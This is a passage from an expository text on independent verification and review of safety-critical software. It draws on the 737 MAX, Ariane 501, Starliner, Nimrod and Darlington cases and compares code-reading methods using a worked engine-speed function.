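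Easterbrook, who worked at NASA's IV&V facility, wrote in 1996 that the few quantitative studies appeared to show IV&V paying for itself several times over. He also called the studies "fraught with methodological difficulties" and said there was no generally accepted way to measure how effective a particular IV&V contract was, despite strong pressure within NASA to measure it.

### What an independent team costs

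Most estimates of an independent team's cost fall between 10 and 30% of the cost of development. Arthur and Nance report that R. O. Lewis, who wrote a 1992 textbook on the subject, estimated 10 to 18%, with the lower figures for larger projects. Wallace and Fujii give 10 to 30%. Easterbrook's figure for typical practice is only "a few percent". The differences may partly reflect how much of the software each team examines. The Shuttle's team, for example, concentrated on ascent and descent.

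Arthur and Nance also express the team's cost as a share of the software's lifetime cost. If maintenance accounts for 60% of the lifetime cost, a team that takes up 18% of the development cost takes up 7.2% of the total.

Managers also have to budget for the developers' time, because developers explain the system to the checkers, attend extra meetings, answer reports in writing and deal with reports that turn out to be wrong. At Goddard, this extra work probably cost more than the independent team. Wallace and Fujii advise teams to concentrate on the critical parts of the software, hold back inaccurate or trivial reports, and choose analysts who already know the field so that the developers do not have to train them.

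The National Research Council nevertheless sees the greatest value of V&V in this interaction, because it gives developers constant feedback. The Council also warns against judging a V&V team only by the number of discrepancies it finds. If developers work more carefully because they expect their work to be checked, that number will fall even though the team is doing its job.

For the most dangerous systems, savings on corrections matter less than preventing accidents. IV&V for the Shuttle cost about $3.2 million a year, and Easterbrook puts the cost of replacing a shuttle at about $2 billion. Even without counting the lives of the crew, the work was worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of losing a shuttle by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1 in 600. A reduction that small is plausible but practically impossible to measure with a handful of spacecraft. When NASA's managers considered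 ending the contract, they therefore could not have used the accident record to tell whether IV&V was worth its cost.

### Why the results differ

Goddard's and Virginia Tech's results on the cost of corrections can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Virginia Tech measured the average time it took to remove an error. Goddard compared the cost of late errors with that of the project's average error, a ratio that would stay the same if every correction took half as long. Virginia Tech's measure also leaves out the independent team's hours, so a project can halve its correction time and still cost more overall.

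The two studies disagree about the quality of the finished software. The Virginia Tech group with the independent team produced the more robust program, while the Goddard projects with an independent team had above-average error rates in operation. Virginia Tech's comparison was probably fairer because both groups were building the same thing, but Goddard's was more realistic, with experienced staff, a launch deadline and real users reporting the errors. One study covered two programs and the other four, so ordinary differences between programmers could have produced either result.

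Independent verification appeared to help with requirements at both Goddard and Virginia Tech. At Goddard, requirements errors were the only kind that clearly declined. At Virginia Tech, the independent team found ambiguous and unclear statements in the requirements and design documents, and Arthur and Nance report that this kept the developers from building further errors on them. Radatz also estimated that the benefit is much greater when verification starts early, and Lewis thought that checking requirements gave the best return of any work an independent team does.

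The engine-speed function suggests why. Its author misread "reject" and saw no need to ask what it meant. A newcomer who reads the requirement before coding starts does not know what the developers intend and may well ask what the controller should do with a rejected reading. Answering then takes a minute and changes one line of a document. If the question comes up after coding, the developers have to write a new function and new tests, and find every other part of the controller that relied on the steady 800 rpm.

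## How reviewing organisations lose their independence

A reviewer can be independent on the organisation chart and still be unable to judge the work. The reviewer may lack information that the developer holds, or depend on the developer for money or time. The review may come too late to change anything, or nobody may be required to act on its findings. Official inquiries into accidents and near misses have found all of these problems, often several in the same case.

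### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, a flight-control function that Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On both flights a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

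The US regulator, the FAA, delegates much of the work of checking a new airliner to authorised representatives, who judge on its behalf whether the design meets the rules. These representatives are employees of the manufacturer, such as Boeing, which pays them and manages their careers.

The safety assessment that Boeing had given the FAA described an early version of MCAS, which worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The early version acted only when there were signs of both a high nose and a hard manoeuvre, but the new one could act on the reading of a single nose-angle sensor.

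Boeing did not send the FAA a revised assessment. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, had concluded in 2019 that FAA engineers would probably have examined this new use of the stabiliser more closely if they had been better informed.

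Several of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about a 2012 simulator session, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

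In its announcement of the report, the House Committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral. But the finding that matters most here, that the FAA's engineers were working from an outdated description, also has support from outside the committee.

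### Ariane 501

Reviewers can lack essential information even when nobody hides it. On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence because it lost all guidance information. The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion. The project had taken this unit and much of its software from the older Ariane 4.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the conversion of a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large, the processor raised an error and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an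 error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The developers had known that such conversions could fail. They left three of the seven unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin kept those values small. That was true on Ariane 4. The reviewers of Ariane 5 had a specification, documents justifying the design and a unit with a good flight record, but not the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Even an independent checker who compared the code with that specification had no reason to object.

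System tests could have exposed the problem, but the testers simulated the inertial unit's output instead of using the real unit, partly because it had already passed its own qualification. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board Report* (1996) quotes the Board as finding that the "extensive reviews and tests" did not include adequate analysis and testing of the inertial system.

The Board accepted that errors of this kind are hard to spot in a programme that deals with thousands of problems. Its remedies, which ESA lists in *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, include a separate software review for each item of equipment that contains software, and tests of the complete system with realistic inputs. It also wanted people from outside the project to take part in reviews, and reviewers to examine whether an argument was sound, not just whether the verification was marked as done.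 In the Ariane case, that would have meant asking why the three values had to stay small and whether the reason still held.

### Starliner

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station, ahead of flights with astronauts. The capsule had read the time from its rocket at the wrong moment, so its clock was 11 hours out. After separation, its software fired thrusters as if the mission had reached a different stage. This used so much propellant that the capsule could no longer dock.

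Boeing had tested the software in segments. The test that joined the capsule's software to the rocket's stopped at separation, just before the wrong time would have had visible effects, and the test of the next phase started afresh. A continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, which helps explain why Boeing split the tests. But a fault that arose in one segment and caused harm only in the next could go undetected in both tests.

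While the capsule was in orbit, engineers rechecked other critical code and found a second error. It affected the thruster commands for discarding the service module, which separates before re-entry, and could have driven the module back into the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before landing. The clock fault had prompted the review, so if the launch had gone smoothly, the more dangerous second error might have stayed in the code.

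NASA was buying a transport service at a fixed price and supervised Boeing more lightly than it had its Shuttle contractors. It could see Boeing's test results, but it had too few people close to the software work to notice what the tests left out. Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, acknowledged this in 2020 and said NASA had given more attention to SpaceX, the other contractor, because SpaceX's methods were less familiar. NASA scrutinised Boeing less because of its long record, much as the inertial unit had received less scrutiny because of its record on Ariane 4.

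A joint NASA and Boeing review team made 80 recommendations. Twenty-one concerned testing and simulation, including running the complete mission before each flight with as much real hardware as possible. Others covered who must attend peer reviews and how closely specialists take part in safety-critical work.

### The Nimrod Review

The Nimrod case is the clearest example of an independent adviser endorsing work without checking it, although it was not a software failure. A Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

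Between 2001 and 2005 BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod aircraft, prepared the aircraft's safety case, a documented argument that it was acceptably safe. The customer, a project team in the Ministry of Defence, employed QinetiQ as independent adviser. At a meeting in 2004, BAE Systems presented the work as finished without making plain that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting and later supported the sign-off, although nobody at QinetiQ had read BAE Systems' reports.

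QinetiQ had access to the reports, since it could have asked for them and read them. Haddon-Cave found that it had never clarified its role and had been too compliant. He also blamed BAE Systems, the project team, and a general belief that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe. QinetiQ's work and pay came from the project team, which wanted the safety case completed. The effect of that dependence is hard to separate from carelessness, but an adviser in this position has little to gain from reopening a job that everybody else considers done.

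### Pay and authority

This dependence is stronger when the reviewer works for the developer. According to the House Committee, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered a 2016 survey at Boeing perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Shuttle programme was a milder case. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle managers, but the National Research Council noted that the office received part of its money for checking software from the Shuttle programme.

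A reviewer with secure pay and full information may still be overruled. During certification of the 737 MAX, FAA specialists warned that debris from a bursting engine could cut the cables that control the rudder. The House Committee found that FAA managers overruled them and accepted Boeing's position. The rudder cables played no part in either crash. Managers must sometimes overrule specialists, but in this case Boeing was lobbying the managers who could set the specialists' finding aside.

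### NASA's IV&V programme

NASA's IV&V staff in West Virginia are technically, managerially and financially independent of the projects they check. Auditors have still found gaps, mostly in which projects the staff get to examine.

NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published its *Audit of Independent Verification and Validation of Software* in March 2003. It found that NASA had not given the independent verification and validation (IV&V) facility a complete list of its software projects. The facility was supposed to use such a list to decide which projects needed assessment and to advise their managers, and without one it could not tell which projects it was missing. The Inspector General recommended that NASA regularly provide a complete list. NASA's management agreed with the intent of the recommendation and began corrections.

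By the time of a second audit, *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), NASA was identifying the right projects but could not pay to check them all. It selected 17 projects for the 2014 financial year. The budget request would have covered nine, and an extra $7.8 million from Congress paid for four more. The other four had to accept the risk or reduce it another way.

The auditors followed up one earlier project that had not had IV&V, a communications satellite called TDRS-K. NASA had marked its software as a candidate for IV&V in 2009 but had no money for it. The project arranged additional checks by people who had not developed the software, but it still managed and paid for them itself. After launch, the flight software let noise from a gyroscope disturb the satellite's manoeuvres, and controllers had to send up a fix.

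The Inspector General said that the IV&V staff had rated reaching orbit as a high-risk function and could have examined the gyroscope code, but did not claim that they would have caught the fault. Nobody had recorded the problem in the project's risk database either, where managers of similar projects might have seen it. One of the four projects left out in 2014 was TDRS-L, the next satellite in the series. NASA agreed to document the risk whenever a project goes without IV&V, but this does not increase the amount of code reviewed.

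Much of the missing money was spent on a building. NASA spent $37.5 million on the programme in 2013, a third of it on facilities and running the programme. Over 20 years the agency had paid $82.8 million to operate and maintain a building owned by a university corporation, including $993,000 to replace the roof, although the original grant had made the corporation responsible for such costs. The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years.

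Financial independence protects checkers from the project they are checking, but not from the agency that funds both. In mid-2025, the White House proposed cutting funding for NASA's IV&V programme from $43.3 million in 2024 to $13.8 million in the 2026 financial year, according to Beard's *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*. That would be a 68% cut, compared with 24% for NASA as a whole over the same period, calculated from the totals in its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Most of the remaining money was for the Moon and Mars programmes. When Beard's newspaper asked how the cut would affect staff and work, NASA referred it to a general statement about the budget.

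Congress rejected most of the overall cut. NASA received $24.4 billion for 2026, and the account that had supplied about nine-tenths of the IV&V money received $3 billion, according to the Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. These totals do not show how much of the money went to IV&V. The White House has since requested a third less for that account for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee, in its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report*, proposes instead to keep NASA's total budget at its 2026 level.

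The programme is working on Orion, the lunar landers and a planned space reactor. NASA credits one of its engineers with finding more than 70 issues in the Gateway lunar station and the reactor project that could have affected their missions. In 2014, 224 of the programme's 273 people were contractors. The move of 49 staff into the civil service suggests that NASA intends to continue the work, because an agency can usually end a contract more easily than it can dismiss a civil servant.

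### The case for delegated review

Regulators and manufacturers defend delegation because the people who understand a new flight-control system best are usually its designers, and a government office can rarely hire enough of them. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that doing all the delegated work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue. The National Research Council also considered familiarity with the system an advantage of using checkers from inside the developer's company.

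These are serious arguments, and the Nimrod case partly supports them, because an outside company with a duty to advise added nothing. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases, produced largely in-house by people who knew the aircraft rather than by more outside consultants, with a strong, separate authority to regulate them. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

The inquiries into the 737 MAX did not call for an end to delegation either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to have enough experienced specialists in the office that oversaw Boeing, and Boeing's representatives to be able to talk to them without fear of punishment. Congress also kept delegation but strengthened FAA oversight in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes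 to systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each representative, and the law forbids the company to interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates decisions about a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

The reason for that last rule is that delegation is safest for familiar equipment, where the regulator already knows what can go wrong. MCAS looked familiar to the FAA because Boeing had presented it as an addition to an existing system for adjusting the stabiliser. A regulator that lets the developer decide what counts as new has delegated the most important judgement. To make that judgement itself, it needs at least a few engineers of its own who can tell when a change presented as small is significant.

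## How to review code that someone else wrote

Reviewers who have full information, secure pay and the authority to object can still approve a faulty program after reading it. Software engineers have developed several reading methods to make this less likely. The methods differ mainly in what the reviewer has to write down. They require written work because a reviewer who only has to say "approved" can do so without understanding the code.

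### A function with two mistakes

Suppose the programmer of the engine-speed function now knows what "reject" means and rewrites it. The requirement has also become more precise: accept speeds from 800 to 6,000 rpm inclusive, reject all others, and report a sensor fault if there is no valid reading. When the sensor's cable breaks, the software that reads the sensor supplies NaN ("not a number"), a special value that stands for a missing or impossible number. The new function looks like this:

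```
function check_speed(speed):
    if speed <= 800:  return REJECTED
    if speed > 6000:  return REJECTED
    return speed
```

The first comparison should be `<`, because 800 is a permitted speed. The function also doesn't check for NaN. Any `<=` or `>` comparison with NaN is false, so neither test rejects it and the function returns it as a valid speed. If the controller is meant to cut the fuel when the speed exceeds 5,800, that comparison will also be false, so a broken cable will disable the protection against a runaway engine.

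A reviewer who reads the function line by line checks whether each line makes sense. The first line rejects low speeds, the second rejects high ones, and the third returns whatever is left. A careful reader may notice `<=` in one line and `>` in the next, and check which limit the requirement includes. The missing test is harder to notice because there is no faulty line to look at.

A different reviewer writes down the expected behaviour before opening the code. Working from the requirement and the sensor software's documentation, the reviewer lists every kind of input, adds values on and beside each limit, and fills in the second column of the table below. The reviewer then traces each input through the code and fills in the third column.

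| Input | Expected result | Result of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 799 | rejection | rejection |
| 800 | 800 | **rejection** |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 6,001 | rejection | rejection |
| NaN (broken cable) | sensor fault | **NaN, as a good speed** |

Both mistakes are now easy to see. But the method is only as good as the list of inputs, and a reviewer who hadn't looked at the sensor documentation would probably have left out the last row.

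### Fagan inspection

The best-known review procedure came from IBM in 1976. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes one inspection for a program's detailed design and another for its code, held after the code compiles cleanly and before anyone tests it. A good team has four people: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator. The moderator should be a competent programmer who has some training in the role and preferably comes from an unrelated project. If one person designed, coded and tested the program, that person acts as the designer and other programmers take the coder's and tester's roles.

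The inspection has five stages:

1. **Overview.** The team learns what the program is for and how it fits together. Fagan considered this stage necessary for designs but not for code.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the material alone in order to understand it, and looks at which types of error recent inspections found most often.
3. **Meeting.** A reader chosen by the moderator paraphrases the material, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. The others ask questions, but only until they recognise an error. The moderator notes its type and severity, and the team moves on without looking for a solution.
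4. **Rework.** The designer or coder resolves everything in the moderator's report, which is due within a day of the meeting.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator confirms that the author has dealt with every issue. If the rework changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

In a design inspection, the reader is usually the coder, who has to explain somebody else's work. It also makes sense for someone other than the author to read code aloud. The author of `check_speed` would probably read the first line as "reject speeds below 800", since that was the intention. Another programmer, who has only the code to go by, is more likely to say "800 or below".

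Fagan recommended sessions of no more than two hours, and at most two a day, because teams find fewer errors as they tire. The recommended reading rates for systems programming, such as work on an operating system, are much slower than the rates Fagan reported for one business application:

| Lines per hour, excluding comments | Design, systems | Code, systems | Design, application | Code, application |
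|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, per person | 100 | 125 | 898 | 709 |
| Meeting | 130 | 150 | 652 | 539 |

At the slower rate, a two-hour meeting covers 300 lines of code. With preparation and about five hours of rework, those 300 lines take about 22 person-hours, or 75 per 1,000 lines. Fagan called the systems figures conservative and expected teams to replace them with figures from their own projects.

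The application was a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. The design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another eight per thousand, and nobody found any in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The inspections had therefore caught 82% of the known errors. About half of the errors were in the logic, and most of those were omissions, like the missing test for NaN. In one systems programming case, the two inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

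These percentages are probably too high, since they leave out errors that nobody has discovered. Fagan also developed the method himself, and he warned that the results were not typical of every situation. In a more informative comparison within IBM, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code that had gone through walk-throughs, which are looser meetings led by the author. The design inspection saved a net 94 hours of programmers' time per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51, but a third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more than it saved.

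A team that knows its usual detection rate can also estimate how many errors it has missed. If it normally finds half the errors and has just found 10 in a module, about 10 probably remain, and the module may need another inspection or a rewrite. The estimate depends on the team recording the errors it finds, which is one reason for Fagan's rule that managers must never use inspection results to judge programmers.

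A column in Communications of the ACM reports that several later studies concluded that the inspection meeting was not, or probably not, worth holding. One of these studies, a 1997 survey by Bruce Hungerford, found that meetings delayed projects by an average of two weeks. Fagan had observed that inspectors found far fewer errors during preparation than in the meeting. But his inspectors used preparation to understand the code and left most of the searching for the meeting, so this does not show how many errors they could have found alone.

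### Checklists and perspectives

A checklist gives readers specific things to search for. One of Fagan's code questions is whether the program tests the correct condition, which would direct a reader to the `<=` in `check_speed`. A design question is whether the program explicitly tests all the unique values of its inputs, which might lead the reader to NaN. Fagan advised teams to build their lists by inspecting some typical code and analysing the errors they found. Such a list is based on the team's past errors, so a team that has never had trouble with NaN probably won't have a question about it.

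Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer a role and a matching task. For `check_speed`, one reviewer might act as a tester and write test cases, while another acts as the programmer of the fuel control and works out what the fuel control will do with each possible result. The tester will probably try 800, and the fuel-control programmer has a good reason to ask what arrives when the cable breaks. The idea is that reviewers with different tasks will find different defects, so the team misses fewer.

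According to a rule of thumb by Barry Boehm and Victor Basili, perspective-based reviews catch 35% more defects than undirected reviews. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Active design reviews*, repeats this rule and gives 60% as the share of defects that peer reviews catch. If an undirected review caught 60 out of 100 defects, a perspective-based review would catch 81.

Other researchers have disputed the size of the gain and the explanation for it. Basili helped develop the method, and experiments elsewhere did not always reproduce its advantage. In 2000, Björn Regnell and colleagues tested the explanation by having students review the same requirements document from different perspectives. The students' perspective made no significant difference to how many defects they found or which ones. Any benefit may have come simply from having a definite task.

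There is also less evidence about code than the rule of thumb suggests. Lott and Rombach classify scenario-based reading, the family that includes this method, as a technique for requirements documents. Finding a contradiction between two paragraphs is different from noticing that a comparison with NaN is false, so the 35% figure is weak support for using the method on code.

### Active design reviews

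A reviewer can tick "yes" beside every question on a checklist without studying the program. Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, tried to prevent this while the US Naval Research Laboratory was redeveloping the flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. In the conventional reviews they had seen, reviewers received a mass of documents three or four weeks in advance, read what they could, and then attended a presentation by the designers. Every reviewer was responsible for the whole design, so no part got concentrated attention. Reviewers who were unsure of themselves could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

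In an active design review, the designers ask the questions and the reviewers have to answer them. The designers first write down the assumptions behind each module, for example that the system is always in at least one operating mode. They then prepare separate questionnaires for reviewers with different knowledge. In a review of the modules that controlled a Navy aircraft's devices, experts on each device judged whether the assumptions would still hold if a newer model replaced it. Programmers who had worked with such devices judged whether the module offered everything other programs would need. Avionics programmers, who did not have to know the particular device, checked the module's functions against its assumptions.

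One question for the avionics programmers was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" Parnas and Weiss avoided asking whether such an assumption existed, because a reviewer could say "yes" without looking. For some questions, the reviewer had to write a small program that used the design. The designers read the answers, met the reviewers individually or in small groups, and could ask them to defend their answers. The designers then revised the documents.

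The method is easy to adapt to code. A reviewer can say yes to "Does the function handle the limits correctly?" without checking. A reviewer who is asked "Which line determines the result for a speed of exactly 800, and what is that result?" has to find the mistake or give an answer that is visibly wrong. A good question for the other mistake is "What values can the sensor software supply, and what does the function return for each?"

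Authors are unlikely to ask reviewers about something they have overlooked, so Parnas and Weiss also had a few people review the design as a whole. They report that active reviews found many more errors than conventional ones would have, but they give no counts, so the case for the method rests on the reasoning behind it.

### Reading by stepwise abstraction

In reading by stepwise abstraction, the reviewer receives the code without its specification and writes a specification from the code. The reviewer starts with the smallest pieces, describes exactly what each one does, and combines the descriptions into larger ones until they cover the whole program. The reviewer opens the official specification only after finishing this work, and then compares the two specifications.

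The first line of `check_speed` rejects any value of 800 or less. The second rejects any value above 6,000 that gets that far, and the third returns everything else unchanged. Together, they reject values up to and including 800 and values above 6,000, and return all others, including NaN. Suppose the function that calls `check_speed` contains this:

```
reading = check_speed(read_sensor())
if reading != REJECTED:  current_speed = reading
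```

The reviewer can now use the description of `check_speed` without rereading its code. The two lines store the reading if it is above 800 and no more than 6,000, store NaN if the cable is broken, and otherwise keep the previous speed. The reviewer compares this with the specification and finds that the lines handle 800 incorrectly and do not report a sensor fault.

The description has to be exact. A reviewer who writes that the function "returns speeds between the limits" has described what the author probably meant and missed both mistakes. Withholding the specification helps prevent this, though names and comments can still suggest what the author intended. The method also exposes behaviour that nobody asked for, which a reviewer who starts from a list of expected results may never look for.

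### Experiments on reading and testing

Basili and Selby describe the classic experiment on stepwise abstraction in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal article 1987; reprinted in Boehm, Rombach and colleagues, *Foundations of Empirical Software Engineering*, 2005). Thirty-two professional programmers and 42 advanced students searched for faults in short programs using three techniques: reading by stepwise abstraction; functional testing, in which they chose test inputs from the specification, including values at the limits; and structural testing, in which they chose inputs that would run every statement in the code.

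The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading also found faults faster, at about 3.3 an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. Readers were the most accurate at estimating what share of the faults they had found, and functional testers the least. An accurate estimate helps safety reviewers decide when to stop looking.

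The students' results were less favourable to reading. In one group, reading and functional testing found about the same number of faults, and both found more than structural testing. In another group, there was no difference between the three. The students also did not find faults faster by reading. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* cites Basili and Selby for the claim that code reading finds about 80% more faults an hour, but their result applies only to the professionals.

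Most replications with students have found no advantage for reading. In 1997, Murray Wood and colleagues had 47 students apply similar techniques to small programs. The techniques were about equally effective, though which one did best depended on the program and its faults. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues repeated their experiment eight times at four sites for *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (2012). Both testing techniques found more defects than reading by stepwise abstraction, whose results varied greatly from program to program.

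Experience could plausibly explain the difference, because a reader has to know the programming language well to describe code exactly, while a tester can run the code to see what it does. But only one of these experiments included professionals, and the programs and faults differed too. The most practical finding, from Wood and colleagues, was that the techniques were consistently much more effective in combination. In `check_speed`, a test at 800 would quickly expose the boundary error, while a reader might be the first to ask about a broken cable. An organisation that replaced its tests with reading because of the 1985 result would lose that benefit.

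### The Darlington shutdown systems

These experiments used programs that one person could read in a few hours. At Darlington, a nuclear power station east of Toronto, engineers reviewed the software that shuts down the reactors in the same way, by describing the code and comparing the description with the requirements. In *Software Inspections We Can Trust*, Parnas (2002) later called software "devilishly hard to inspect" and recommended using mathematical documents to divide the work into sections.

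Each Darlington reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Lawford and Wassyng describe such a system as a watchdog, separate from the computers that control the plant. Each system has three channels with their own computers, and two of the three channels must agree before the system shuts the reactor down. The utility, Ontario Hydro, had decided to put all the decision-making logic in software, and its contractor AECL developed the systems.

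*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reconstructs what followed, using documents and interviews with all sides. Canada's nuclear regulator had accepted the idea of software shutdown systems in 1982, but by the end of 1986 it found the documents so hard to review that it could not tell whether the code was right. It hired David Parnas, who recommended restructuring the software. Ontario Hydro and AECL objected that testing had revealed no safety problem and that a rewrite could introduce new errors. According to slides from Queen's University, where Parnas then worked, many design documents did not exist, and the industry had no agreed, measurable definition of acceptable safety-critical software.

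By January 1989 the two sides were deadlocked. Parnas then proposed a review that would show whether the existing code met its requirements and did nothing else. Ontario Hydro agreed, and divided the work with AECL among three groups:

- Dominic Chan of AECL led the group that rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. At most three people worked on them. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, state that Parnas had suggested writing this document without reference to the code.
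- Rick Hohendorf of Ontario Hydro led the group that worked out, routine by routine, what the code computed, and put the results into tables of their own.
- Glenn Archinoff of Ontario Hydro led the group that matched the variables in the two sets of tables and checked whether the tables agreed.

Each table lists the possible conditions and the result for each one. No two conditions may be true at once, and together they must cover every possibility. In the later redesign, for example, operators use an ON button to request a special limit on reactor power and an OFF button to cancel it. The table has four rows: neither button pressed, only OFF, only ON, and both. A prose requirement could easily leave out the last case, but the table specifies that the request stands. For the engine-speed requirement, the rows "below 800", "800 to 6,000" and "above 6,000" would not cover every possibility,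 because none of them includes NaN, and this omission would be visible before anyone wrote the code.

The three groups had no members in common, but they all worked for the developer or its customer, so the regulator did its own check. Its consultant, Richard Taylor, reviewed the comparisons, redid many of them, and questioned Ontario Hydro whenever his results differed from the originals.

The work took about 35 person-years. At the busiest times, 25 to 30 people worked on it, and Archinoff could take the best staff in the company. The team had no specialised tools and typed the code tables into Microsoft Excel. Completion was always "two weeks away", and Alan Wassyng, a consultant hired for six weeks, stayed for almost ten months. The finished specifications, code and proofs filled 25 thick binders for each shutdown system.

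The interviewees gave conflicting figures for the size of the software, but one account gives about 26,000 lines for both systems. At Fagan's rates, inspecting that much code would take roughly one person-year. The comparison with Darlington exaggerates the difference, because the groups there also had to invent their method and write new requirements. They were also reviewing code not designed for this kind of analysis, and Parnas thought rewriting it would have shortened the work.

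Verification accounted for a quarter of the 16 million Canadian dollars spent on the shutdown computers. Craigen and colleagues report that software problems also held up the licence by at least two to three months, which cost 20 million dollars a month in interest. Ontario Hydro had expected to save 1 million dollars by using computers. Parnas points out that vibration and faulty bearings also delayed the station.

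Those involved disagreed about what the review had achieved. Chan said it had revealed no design problems or major discrepancies. Parnas said it had found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the review found discrepancies and that the developers changed the code in the few cases where safety was at issue. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that the software had already been good enough and that they had needed the mathematics only to get the licence. Hohendorf still valued the work because it forced people to study the code in detail, which in the company's experience nobody outside the development group would otherwise do.

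Software Quality Research Laboratory (2005), Parnas's group at the University of Limerick, reports that an inspection at a nuclear plant found 218 discrepancies after six years of careful testing, and that only one error came to light in the next 15 years. The report doesn't name the plant, but the dates fit Darlington. Most of the discrepancies were evidently not dangerous, but such a large number still matters to a regulator because it shows that years of testing had not established what the code did.

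In November 1989, after the review of the first shutdown system, the regulator licensed the first reactor to run at 1% of full power. It allowed full power in February 1990. In its letter, the regulator wrote that the software, "while acceptable for the present, is unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to propose a standard for safety-critical software and then redesign the systems. The regulator was satisfied that the code was safe to run but expected that nobody could change it safely, because each change could require much of the same work again.

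Ontario Hydro used tables from the start of the redesign. Programmers wrote most of the code from them. Verifiers then derived new tables from the code without looking at the design, and compared these tables with the design. Wassyng and Lawford found this surprisingly easy compared with the first review. Engineers also used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to automate part of the comparison between the design and the requirements.

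The team also had to make the tables readable. Reactor specialists had found the original notation, with its brackets and special symbols, almost impossible to follow. They accepted it only after the team removed most of the symbols and turned the tables sideways so that people could read from left to right. The specialists needed to understand the tables because they were best able to judge whether a requirement was right for the reactor.

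Timing remained difficult because the requirements specified how often the software had to re-evaluate certain values, but did not make clear what this meant for values calculated from them. One group concluded that no limit applied to those calculations, while another concluded that no tolerance was allowed. The resulting design differed significantly from what the verifiers expected, and each group cited the precision of the mathematics to support its reading.

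## Why reviewers miss defects in unfamiliar code

Most everyday reviewers use none of these methods. They open a change in a web browser, scroll through the old and new code side by side, and comment on whatever looks wrong. Researchers have studied why competent people miss defects when they work this way. Their subjects were mostly students and developers of commercial or open-source software, not reviewers of safety-critical code, who can rely on written requirements and stricter procedures. The same causes probably affect safety-critical reviewers too, though the percentages may differ.

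Suppose a programmer working on the engine controller lowers the limit in `check_speed` from 800 to 700 so that a warm engine can idle at 750 rpm. The programmer has forgotten that a monitor in another file reads the same sensor and puts the engine into an emergency mode when the speed drops below 800. The controller will now accept 750 rpm as a valid speed and also treat it as an emergency. The reviewer sees only the changed number, which is correct for the new idle speed, and may miss the conflict with the monitor.

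### Not knowing what the change is for

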